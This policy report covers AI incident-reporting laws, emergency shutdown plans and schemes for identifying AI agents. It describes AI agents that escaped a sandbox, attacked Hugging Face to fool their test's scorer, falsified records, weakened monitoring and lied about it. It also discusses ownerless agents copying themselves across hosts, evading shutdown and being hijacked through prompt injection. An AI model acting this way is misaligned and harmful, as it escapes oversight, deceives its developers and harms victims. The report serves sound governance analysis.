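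| | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks, as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |
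| **Illinois, SB 315** | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State emergency management officials | 1 January 2027 |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, alongside binding duties in the AI Act |

In all three states, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

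- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

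A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

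California's lawmakers did not define loss of control, and a developer has to report it under the third category only if somebody gets hurt. A model could copy its weights to a foreign server and run there for a year without meeting the first or third category. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. This spares officials from reading about every near miss, but an early report would help most in those cases.

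The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories. Under its section on deadlines, *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Every frontier developer must report incidents by this deadline, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

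Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its definitions closely track those of the other two states. The law's main addition is a mandatory independent third-party audit. The auditor must list every way the developer has departed from the law, and the developer then has 30 days to send the report to the state and publish a redacted copy, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York had also planned to require an audit, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

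The EU Code asks for an initial report within two days if a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category explicitly includes a model copying out its own weights, so it is the only one under which self-exfiltration could be reportable in itself, before anyone is injured. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that people responding to an emergency may need information within hours or minutes, so even the two-day limit may be too long.

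### Did OpenAI have to report the July incident?

In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey (2026) claims that none of the three state laws would have required a report of the incident. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force in July, but their definitions follow California's so closely that they probably would not have required a report even if they had been.

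Under California's law, the two categories that require death or bodily injury clearly don't apply. The category for catastrophic harm doesn't apply on a natural reading either. OpenAI's agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but nothing published suggests that the damage approached $1 billion.

The deception category is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require any harm. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records, and many attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. The law excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one measured whether agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI could argue more convincingly that the falsified records were small and obvious tests, and that a scoring program is not a safety control. The state would also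 have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and experts disagree about that.

Bailey is therefore right about New York and Illinois, and probably right about California, though the California statute is more open to interpretation than Bailey suggests. Bailey wrote a month before OpenAI and METR published their findings about the falsified records. The cases OpenAI described in October fit the deception category better, since agents weakened the company's monitoring and one then falsely denied it. The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported them, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

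The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack on Hugging Face more naturally. It is less clear whether the Code applied, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

A broader definition would not have changed much in July, because OpenAI told the public two days after it traced the attack to its own agents. The delay came earlier, when staff saw warning signs in May and June and didn't act on them. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to discover incidents sooner, and could even discourage it from looking. Audits might help if auditors ask how a company handled its internal alerts.

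The Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal only months later. Even if the breach had met California's definition, OpenAI would have reported it to Californian officials, who may pass reports to the US federal government or to state agencies. The statute doesn't mention foreign governments, even when one is the victim. Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI in response to the breach.

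The Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, and OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Alex Goryachev, who commented on the request, discusses monitoring models during training and evaluation, with a set process for reporting anomalies before any decision to release a model. That would cover the period when OpenAI's agents first began leaving each other notes.

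### Emergency plans

A report is useful only if its recipient can act on it. Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official order a developer to switch off a misbehaving model. An official would have to use other powers, such as those over crime, national security or emergencies, most of which predate AI agents.

In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND wrote one of the first plans for a loss-of-control emergency. They concentrate on preparing organisations and coordinating the many parties that would have to respond. They also advise governments to help protect model weights and training techniques, and tell both governments and developers to build a strong safety culture. These measures are sensible ways to prevent an escape from a developer, but they do little about an agent that runs on an open-weight model.

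China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing calls for monitoring and prevention but doesn't establish who would shut down which systems.

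### Circuit-breakers and escalation

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher argues that the right response depends on whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. If it isn't, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are installed in advance and trip automatically. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down this way when a reading goes out of range. Breaking the connection ends the problem, and people can investigate before switching everything back on. He wants the breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged one disconnects the system instead of leaving it running.

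An adversarial system might adapt to a circuit-breaker or wait for it to reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher level of government. Officials would keep each step in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

He divides the measures on both sides into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Escalating measures, for an adversarial system | Circuit-breakers, for an accidental loss of control |
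|---|---|---|
| **0: no serious disruption** | Watch the system more closely, isolate it, or use other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, and steps that need a person's approval |
| **1: serious restrictions** | Split or cut networks, deny the system compute, and coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, and emergency limits on compute |
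| **2: widespread shutdown** | Shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse | Shut systems down in several countries at once and cut infrastructure links across borders |

Class 0 breakers disrupt at most one data centre. Class 2 breakers would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases in which humanity is about to be completely disempowered. He generally advises against automatic breakers at that level, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

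None of these measures destroys the agent, so he treats containment and "threat neutralization" as separate steps. An adversarial system might split its weights among thousands of household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and could reassemble the model when it found reports that the restrictions had ended. If officials lifted the restrictions too early, they would face the same threat again, despite the disruption the shutdown had already caused.

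The distinction is a good guide to what governments should build first. Circuit-breakers are cheap, resemble things regulators already understand and don't require anyone to believe in hostile AI. The distinction is harder to use during an event, because someone has to decide which kind of system they are facing, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. Hugging Face first treated its attacker as an unknown outsider, and many experts assumed it was a foreign government. The agents behind the attack were not hostile to Hugging Face, which would have pointed to an automatic breaker, but that would have been the wrong response because they changed tactics whenever someone blocked them.

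### Last resorts

Vermeer, also at RAND, analysed three options governments would have if a rogue AI system had already spread around the world. Gruetzemacher draws on this analysis.

The mildest option is to release AI software that hunts the rogue system. Gruetzemacher would put it in Class 1. This could avoid shutting down power or the internet, but the software would have to enter computers without their owners' consent, in countries that might regard this as an attack. It would also need to be good at spreading and hard for the rogue system to disable. If its developers made a mistake, they might lose control of it too.

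Shutting down the internet would cut the system off from its copies, customers and suppliers. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption may be enough to slow a system down, though the system would probably keep spreading. Meanwhile, people would lose the ability to make payments and communicate, and much of their ability to coordinate the response. Copies that could run offline would still exist when the internet came back.

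The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a very wide area. This could stop data centres, but it could also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Other nuclear powers would have to believe that the explosions were not the start of a war. Gruetzemacher mentions this only as a possible way of creating Class 2 conditions.

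All three options are far out of proportion to any agent that exists today. An ownerless agent that steals $200 million is a serious criminal problem, but a day without the internet would cost the world far more. These last resorts therefore can't replace the ability to remove a few copies precisely. Gruetzemacher suggests reducing the harm they would cause by strengthening food, medicine and electricity supplies in advance, which would be worth doing anyway because it would also help after a storm or a cyberattack.

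### One agent, five hosts and four countries

Suppose the ownerless translation agent from the earlier test cases starts phishing. It pays five firms in cryptocurrency to host it. Two are in the United States, and the others are in Germany, Australia and Brazil.

A victim probably notices that something is wrong. Each firm sees a small customer that pays on time, and has no reason to connect it with the other four. The model's developer sees nothing, because the copies run on rented machines and send it no traffic. The Observatory learns of the agent only if a victim recognises the sender as an AI agent and posts about it. Suppose an Australian loses her savings and goes to the police, who trace the message to the server in Germany.

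The German firm may then struggle to interpret what it finds. Hugging Face had this problem in July, according to Bailey. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but safety filters blocked them because the work involved real attack code. They instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. Open-weight models help both defenders and ownerless agents because no company can refuse to run them.

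Under the state laws, almost nobody has to report an incident. The laws place the reporting duty on developers of frontier models and none on hosting firms. If the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, its developer has no duty either. Even above that threshold, a fraud that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion is not a critical safety incident unless the model deceived its own developer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting firms to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which phishing for money usually doesn't. The victim could file a report with California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public but is only required to review those from developers.

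The German firm can therefore delete the copy and close the case without telling anyone else. The agent loses a fifth of its capacity and rents a server elsewhere.

**Who may order a shutdown?** Each of the five firms can usually end a customer's contract if it finds fraud. A court or police force can act against a firm in its own country if the evidence meets local standards. Nobody can give an order to all five firms, so investigators would have to ask for help in four legal systems. Gruetzemacher recommends that countries agree in advance on how to carry out simultaneous shutdowns. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, though this incident would probably never qualify as one.

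Timing matters because the agent can replace what it loses. Suppose it needs two days to find a new host and start another copy, and each firm has a 90% chance of acting within those two days. If the firms act independently, the chance that all five do so is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So there is about a 41% chance that at least one copy survives to start again. If the firms act one at a time, a week apart, the agent replaces each lost copy before the next one is removed.

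This case doesn't fit neatly into Gruetzemacher's classes. Class 0 covers measures at a single data centre, and he expects that incidents too big for one data centre will usually involve far more than two or three. Five technicians could remove this agent by deleting five rented servers, and no other customer would notice. That takes little force but a lot of coordination between firms that don't know they share a problem.

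The agent's payments may be the best lead. If one wallet pays all five firms, investigators can follow its payments on the public blockchain from the German host to the other four, then ask the firms to act on the same afternoon. They should also look for payments to a sixth firm. If the agent gave each copy its own wallet, there would be no such trail, and the firms would need another way to recognise that their five customers are the same agent.

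## How agents can be identified, and what exists so far

The five firms hosting the phishing agent could have shared what they knew if each copy had carried an identifier linking it to the others. An aircraft's tail number identifies one particular plane, and an inspector can use it to look up that plane's maintenance records and past incidents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed similar identifiers for AI, so that people would know whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut a system down. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined agent identifiers with identity binding and certification.

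### What each tool proves

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Somebody has to verify that party's identity, for instance from a passport, and then connect it to the agent. Number plates and registries link cars to their owners in a similar way. An agent could be linked to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the company that employs them and an insurer. Their names don't have to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the names and release them when needed, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Binding identifies who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't show that they can still control it.

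Certification means making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after a job. An auditor can check fairly easily whether an agent has access to a bank account, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will never break a safety rule. Chan and colleagues want certificates to contain only claims that people can feasibly verify, because other claims would create false confidence.

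An agent identifier is a record attached to one running agent. It contains a unique code and can include, or link to, the agent's certificates, its past incidents and the person bound to it. Two agents that run the same model need different identifiers, because they have different instructions and memories, and an attacker may have hijacked only one of them. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record has a code, the agent's name and type, its model and version, its published work and a linked human operator, which an ownerless agent would not have.

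The three tools can also work separately. A shop that makes customers log in can already connect an agent's purchases to an account holder, even if the agent has no identifier. An identifier with no other information attached shows only that an agent is the same one as before.

Identifiers alone would not have exposed the phishing agent, because each copy is a separate running agent and would have its own identifier. The firms would also have needed a record of which copy had started which. Chan and colleagues included such links in their 2024 proposal, but the phishing agent starts its own copies and could leave the links out. If every copy had to apply to an outside issuer for an identifier, the issuer would have a better chance of noticing the omission.

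### How a signed credential works

An identifier alone does not prove an agent's identity, since anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter an identifier in transit, forge one and claim that a trusted body had issued it, or attach a genuine one to a different agent.

Digital signatures can defend against these attacks. As with a cryptocurrency wallet, the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A typical signed credential works in four steps:

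1. **Issue.** The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key. An issuer, such as a company or an auditor, checks whatever it has promised to check. It then writes a credential containing the agent's code and public key, any claims about the agent, and an expiry date, and signs it with the issuer's own private key.
2. **Present.** The agent sends the credential with its request. It also signs the details of that request, including the time and a number that it will never use again.
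3. **Check.** The other party uses the issuer's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the credential, and the agent's public key to confirm that the request came from whoever holds the private key. It also checks the expiry date, looks for a revocation, and decides whether it trusts the issuer.
4. **Revoke.** If something goes wrong, the issuer adds the credential to a public list of cancelled ones, notifies the services that accept it, or refuses to renew it.

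The fresh signature in the second step matters because many agents today use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned about these tokens in an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. With fresh signatures, a thief can't reuse a message copied from the agent, but one who copies the private key can still impersonate it.

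Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from theft when nobody checks the list of cancelled credentials. A thief who steals a 24-hour credential at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. Short lifetimes help only if the thief can't renew the credential, and they require an issuer that is always available.

Companies already use short-lived credentials for ordinary software. The SPIFFE standard, for example, covers systems that check details of a running program, such as a fingerprint of its code and the cloud account it runs in, before issuing it a credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, judged this family of standards the only one it assessed that was ready for agents in production. But such a credential shows only that a recognised program is running, not what the program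 will do next.

### Renting a server with and without an identifier

If an agent asks a hosting firm for a server and pays the first month's rent in cryptocurrency, what the firm knows about its customer could vary widely.

| | No identifier | Identifier alone | Identifier bound to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is this a returning customer?** | Perhaps, if it reuses a wallet or internet address | Yes, if it presents the same identifier | Yes, and the firm may notice one person behind several agents |
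| **Does anyone vouch for it?** | No | A certifier may | A certifier may, and a person answers for it |
| **Whom can the police question?** | Anyone they can trace through the payment | The issuer as well | The person |
| **What does a ban achieve?** | Little, if the agent can return with a new wallet | It depends on how hard a new identifier is to get | The firm can refuse the person's other agents too |

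If no person is accountable for an agent's identifier, its value as a safeguard depends mostly on how much a replacement costs. A ban only briefly interrupts an agent that can issue itself a new identifier for free. If every new identifier requires a $500 deposit that the issuer keeps after proven fraud, an agent earning $32 a week after expenses would need almost four months to earn the deposit for each replacement.

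The firm could confirm that an intermediary has verified the person without learning their name, and ask the intermediary to release the name to the police if a victim complains. The firm would still have to delete the server in the meantime, because identifying the person doesn't stop it from running.

A service could also accept agents without identifiers, but on worse terms. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that services keep accepting these agents but perhaps limit how often they can make financial transactions. A hosting firm might rent one small server to an agent without an identifier, but require an identifier to rent ten. That would slow an agent's efforts to copy itself without shutting out honest customers, though the agent could still rent one server from each of ten firms.

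### What is in use in late 2026

Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Several systems for identifying agents exist, but most assume that an agent has an owner who wants to identify it.

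Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents from different organisations find and communicate with each other. Each agent has an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists its name, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card so that others can check whether it has been altered. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the publisher also writes the card, and no third party confirms what is in it. An ownerless agent could publish a valid card that describes the agent as an accountancy firm's assistant.

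Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in the same directory a company uses to manage its employees' accounts, so administrators can limit or disable each agent. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes an Nvidia system that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. These tools could help a company find a forgotten agent if someone registered it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

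Two payment protocols take almost opposite approaches to identification. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for agents that shop on somebody's behalf. The user signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy, and the seller can check it before accepting payment. With x402, introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a website replies to a request with a price and the agent sends back a signed payment from its wallet. The agent needs no account or owner, so x402 makes it easier for ownerless agents to operate, and it identifies only their wallets.

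NIST has moved slowly. In February 2026, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a demonstration project to test how existing standards could work for agents, and a practical guide. The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, a group that includes most of the agents that might be self-sovereign. The paper drew over 600 responses, and a set of design principles followed, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, however, NIST still described the demonstration project as planned (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies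 (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*).

Starting with companies is sensible if the aim is to produce useful guidance quickly, because a company can decide which agents it registers and what they may access. Consumers' agents are harder to identify, as NIST acknowledges, because a business may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the agent logs in with its user's password.

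Checks on customers who rent computing power come closest to addressing ownerless agents, because every agent needs somewhere to run. Cloud companies commonly ask for a payment card and contact details, mainly to make sure they get paid. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. But agents can use other providers, such as SporeStack, which rented servers to EternalSeedBox for Bitcoin, and Conway Cloud, which lets an agent register with only a wallet. Even a thorough check that identifies who opened the account doesn't identify the program running on the server.

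| System | Is it voluntary? | Does it cover an agent with no owner? |
|---|---|---|
| **A2A agent cards** | Yes | It can, but the card proves little |
| **Entra Agent ID and similar products** | Yes | No, unless a company registered the agent before abandoning it |
| **AP2** | Yes | Not as intended, because a user has to sign the mandate |
| **x402** | Yes | Yes, but it identifies only a wallet |
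| **NIST's project** | Yes, and unfinished | Not in its first phase |
| **Customer checks by cloud providers** | Mostly | Only where the provider verifies a real person; the agent would then need to borrow an identity |

Other groups are trying to fill the gaps. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents an open framework, Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS), whose name echoes banks' know-your-customer checks. According to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026), the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, and GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, are also working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval.

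*Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry designed mainly for autonomous entities, from cloud agents to robots. It would issue credentials that websites could check with software they already have. Such a registry could suit an ownerless agent much better than a company directory. But the proposal is a draft, the version published in May expired on 24 November, and nothing requires an agent to register.

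### Gaps in the standards

Otsuka and colleagues found that no single standard covers an agent from registration to retirement. They identify five gaps, which they call structural because engineering alone won't close them. The best documented gap concerns delegation.

Suppose a user allows an agent to spend $100 on hosting. That agent hires a second with a $50 limit, and the second hires a third. The third agent should not be able to spend more than $50, and a hosting firm should be able to trace the third agent's permission back to the user. OAuth 2.0, the standard that many websites use to give one program limited access to another, handles a single step of this chain well, but no protocol in use can prove which person authorised an agent three or four steps down.

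Calling this gap structural seems too pessimistic, because each agent could sign the permission it passes on. Much of what Otsuka and colleagues find missing is a common format for these signatures and a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. Blockchain Commons has proposed labels for recording who authorised an agent and within what limits. These would help with the vocabulary, though they don't prove that the authorisation is genuine. Assigning legal responsibility along the chain is harder, because companies in several countries may be involved.

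A credential can establish which agent is making a request, but not whether the agent is still trying to do what its user wanted. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most fundamental gap, and ordinary engineering cannot close it. Passports don't show a traveler's intentions either, and border officials still find them useful. The limitation matters more for agents because a few lines of text can change an agent's goal in the middle of a task.

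Strict rules can also make agents harder to monitor, because employees whose company blocks every agent without an approved credential may run theirs on outside services. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, yet monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. Small developers would also find the requirements harder to meet than large companies would, so a hosting firm that refused all agents without corporate credentials would turn away many honest hobbyists along with the ownerless agents it wanted to exclude.

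It is also unclear how much overhead verification would add, since large numbers of agents may need to verify each other constantly. Otsuka and colleagues call for measurements of this overhead and for ways to verify many requests together. Checking a few signatures would cost almost nothing compared with the rent for a server, but that cost could matter more for agents making thousands of payments worth a fraction of a cent each.

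The remaining gap is the integrity of the identity, because a valid credential can end up with the wrong agent or with an agent that someone else controls.

### How valid credentials mislead

A thief could use a stolen credential to make their own agent look like a trustworthy one. Keeping the credential's private key in a trusted execution environment, as some builders of ownerless agents do, would make the key harder to copy. But a thief who takes over the trustworthy agent's machine may not need to copy the key if that agent will sign whatever the thief asks it to.

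Renting an identity is harder to prevent than stealing one because the owner cooperates. For $100, somebody could pass an identity check, agree to answer for an agent, and then give up control of it, all without a forged signature. Criminals already pay people to open bank accounts for them and could presumably do the same with agents. Issuers could limit how many agents one person may register, and courts could hold that person liable. The police could at least question them, though they might not know where the agent runs.

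Identifiers can also help attackers choose which agents to target. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of an agent's activity could reveal which agents handle valuable transactions and which websites they visit. An attacker could then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

Such an attack, called prompt injection, can leave a compromised agent with a valid identifier. Suppose the agent renting a server reads a help page containing hidden instructions to send its savings to another wallet. If it obeys, the hosting firm's checks would all still pass, because its credential hasn't expired, its signature is fresh and the right person is bound to it. Otsuka and colleagues suggest connecting credentials to monitoring, so that unusual behaviour triggers revocation. That could limit the damage, but it requires someone to watch the agent, and false alarms would cut off uncompromised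 agents.

Several agents may also share one identifier. If someone copies an agent together with its private key, a hundred copies can present the same credential. A service that counts credentials would treat them as one customer, while a voting or rating system that counts each running agent separately could accept a hundred votes from them. Agents can also share credentials without any attack, and according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys. Revoking a shared credential stops every copy that depends on it, which is useful against a criminal agent but could shut down a whole business because of one faulty copy.

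Some proposals include a fingerprint of the model in the credential, so that changing the model invalidates the credential. This would detect a swapped model, but not an exact copy or a prompt injection, since neither changes the model's weights. An agent that regularly retrained its own model would need a new credential each time, which might give the issuer a useful chance to check the agent.

A signature confirms only that the issuer made a claim, so these systems depend on issuers to check that the claim is true. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them at all. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because dubious websites had more to gain from a badge. Agents could face the same problem, since an agent planning to defraud strangers has more reason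 to buy a certificate than a translation agent with loyal customers. Chan and colleagues recommend supervising certifiers and making them disclose how they check.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that a user is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer checks each person, perhaps in person or from an official document, and gives them only one credential. The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a typical design, each website receives its own code for the same person, so it can refuse that person a second account but can't match its users with those of another website.

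Websites could use these credentials to reserve some services for people. They could also accept an agent if its user has one, which would show that a real person is behind it. Chan and colleagues mention this as a form of identity binding that reveals very little about the user. A hosting firm, for example, might allow each person five servers without learning anyone's name. This would protect whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous, but if an agent committed fraud, the police could not use the credential to identify its user.

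A personhood credential also doesn't prove that a human is using the account at that moment, because its holder can lend it to an agent. An ownerless agent could not honestly get its own credential, but it could pay a person to lend it theirs. If the issuer gives each person only one, an agent that wants a thousand accounts on the same website has to recruit a thousand people. Recruiting them would slow the agent down much more than solving a thousand CAPTCHAs, but it would have to recruit only one person if it needed only one server.

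## Does governing agents depend on identifying them?

Criminals can steal or rent an agent's identifier, and an agent can try to do without one. Dean Ball nevertheless argues in Hyperdimensional (September 2026) that people will not be able to govern AI agents unless they can identify them. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Laws deter and punish only when somebody can attribute an act to someone.
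2. An agent without an owner has nobody behind it to sue, fine or arrest.
3. Such an agent still needs compute, money and accounts, and it has to get them from others.
4. Those who supply these things can refuse an agent that doesn't identify itself, or one that is on a blacklist.
5. Governing AI "in any meaningful sense" therefore depends on a system for identifying agents and their users.

The first four steps give a good reason to think that identification would help people control ownerless agents. The conclusion also requires ruling out other ways to control them, which these steps don't do. Ball defends part of this missing step by pointing out that nobody can impose alignment methods on every AI company. Banning open-weight models would not prevent ownerless agents either, and Ball thinks people may even want more such models to defend themselves with. Ball doesn't discuss having hosting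 companies watch for suspicious behaviour, or making software and banks harder to attack.

### The system Ball proposes

Ball compares an agent's identifier to a US Social Security number, which a person receives as a child and keeps until death. People would need identifiers as well. An agent working for someone would show everyone it deals with whose agent it is, and in many cases the law would require this. An ownerless agent would have its own identifier and could keep trading as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, it would go on a blacklist, lose access to the legitimate economy and have its assets frozen.

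Some activities would stay off limits even to law-abiding ownerless agents. For example, Ball doesn't want them to buy the houses on a street and demolish them with an internet-connected bulldozer. By default, only an agent with a human responsible for it could buy property or operate heavy equipment.

Ball leaves open whether the identifier should refer to one running agent or to a model family. If each running agent had its own identifier, companies could ban an offender without affecting other agents, but the offender might already have made a copy with a clean record. If the identifier referred to a model family, one agent's crimes could put every ownerless agent running on the same model on the blacklist. Ball suggests this collective punishment might encourage the AI agents doing research inside AI companies to align their successors well.

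Ball also says that the threshold would need to be much higher than one crime. Suppose 1,000 ownerless agents run on the same model and each has a 0.1% chance of committing a crime in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. With a threshold of one crime, an honest agent would have little to gain from staying honest, because it would probably be blacklisted anyway.

A lineage, meaning an agent and the copies descended from it, may be a better unit to govern than either. The copies often share money and methods, and banning all of them would not affect unrelated agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want identifiers to record this kind of ancestry because agents can split, copy themselves and merge.

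Their own design came out of an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies. An independent registry would record the person or company responsible for each agent and issue the agent a pseudonymous identifier. A business could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's model and permissions. The responsible person's name could stay with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process.

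Businesses would therefore not normally see whose agent they were dealing with, whereas under Ball's proposal they would. The more important difference is that every agent in this design must have a responsible person or company, so an ownerless agent could not register. The design would work well for tracing harm to an owner, but Ball is mainly worried about agents without owners.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful?

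Identifying agents is not enough to govern them because, as Hu and Rong note, punishing the person who launched an agent may not stop it. Shruti Rajagopalan allows for this by including suspension among six proposed layers of regulation, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The other five are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, and traceability over the agent's life. The proposal is modelled on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and commercial road vehicles. Officials can look up a plane's owner in an aircraft register, for example, but they need a separate power to ground the plane.

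Some kinds of control do not require identification. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. A hosting company can likewise delete a server that sends phishing emails, whoever is behind it. But each company protects only itself this way, and the agent can start again somewhere else with no record of what it did.

Identification is necessary for Ball's preferred policy of letting lawful ownerless agents trade while shutting out criminal ones. Companies can't treat two ownerless agents differently over time unless they can recognise each of them. A government that wanted no ownerless agents wouldn't need to give them identifiers, but would only need companies to check that every agent has a person behind it.

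The weakest claim, that identifying agents helps govern them, is the easiest to defend. How much it would help depends on how many companies require identification and what agents do when those companies turn them away.

### Agents that refuse to register

A criminal agent won't voluntarily register with a system that could blacklist it, but companies can exclude it without its consent. If a hosting company rents only to identified customers, an agent without an identifier can't rent there. The practical difficulties are getting enough companies to require identifiers and telling agents from people.

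Hadfield and colleagues think their system could start without any new law, because companies could adopt existing and proposed technical standards. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect voluntary adoption to fall short for four reasons:

- Some victims never choose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI system drives.
- Some agents will lie about who they are.
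- Some businesses prefer anonymous customers, for example because they launder money.
- Other businesses will avoid asking, since checks cost money and they can't easily be blamed for what they didn't know.

They would therefore require agents to register before doing anything of economic importance, and businesses to check that agents had registered. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

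The two groups disagree partly because they are trying to solve different problems. A voluntary system could work well for agents whose owners want customers to trust them. It would do much less about ownerless agents, because the hosts that earn the most from unidentified customers have the least reason to join.

Arbel and colleagues also say that people buying things for themselves would face no new checks. An agent could then avoid the checks by claiming to be a person, so for server rentals they would probably have to cover every customer. Ball accepts this for large-scale computing, where anonymous accounts would no longer be possible.

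### Moving to hosts that don't ask

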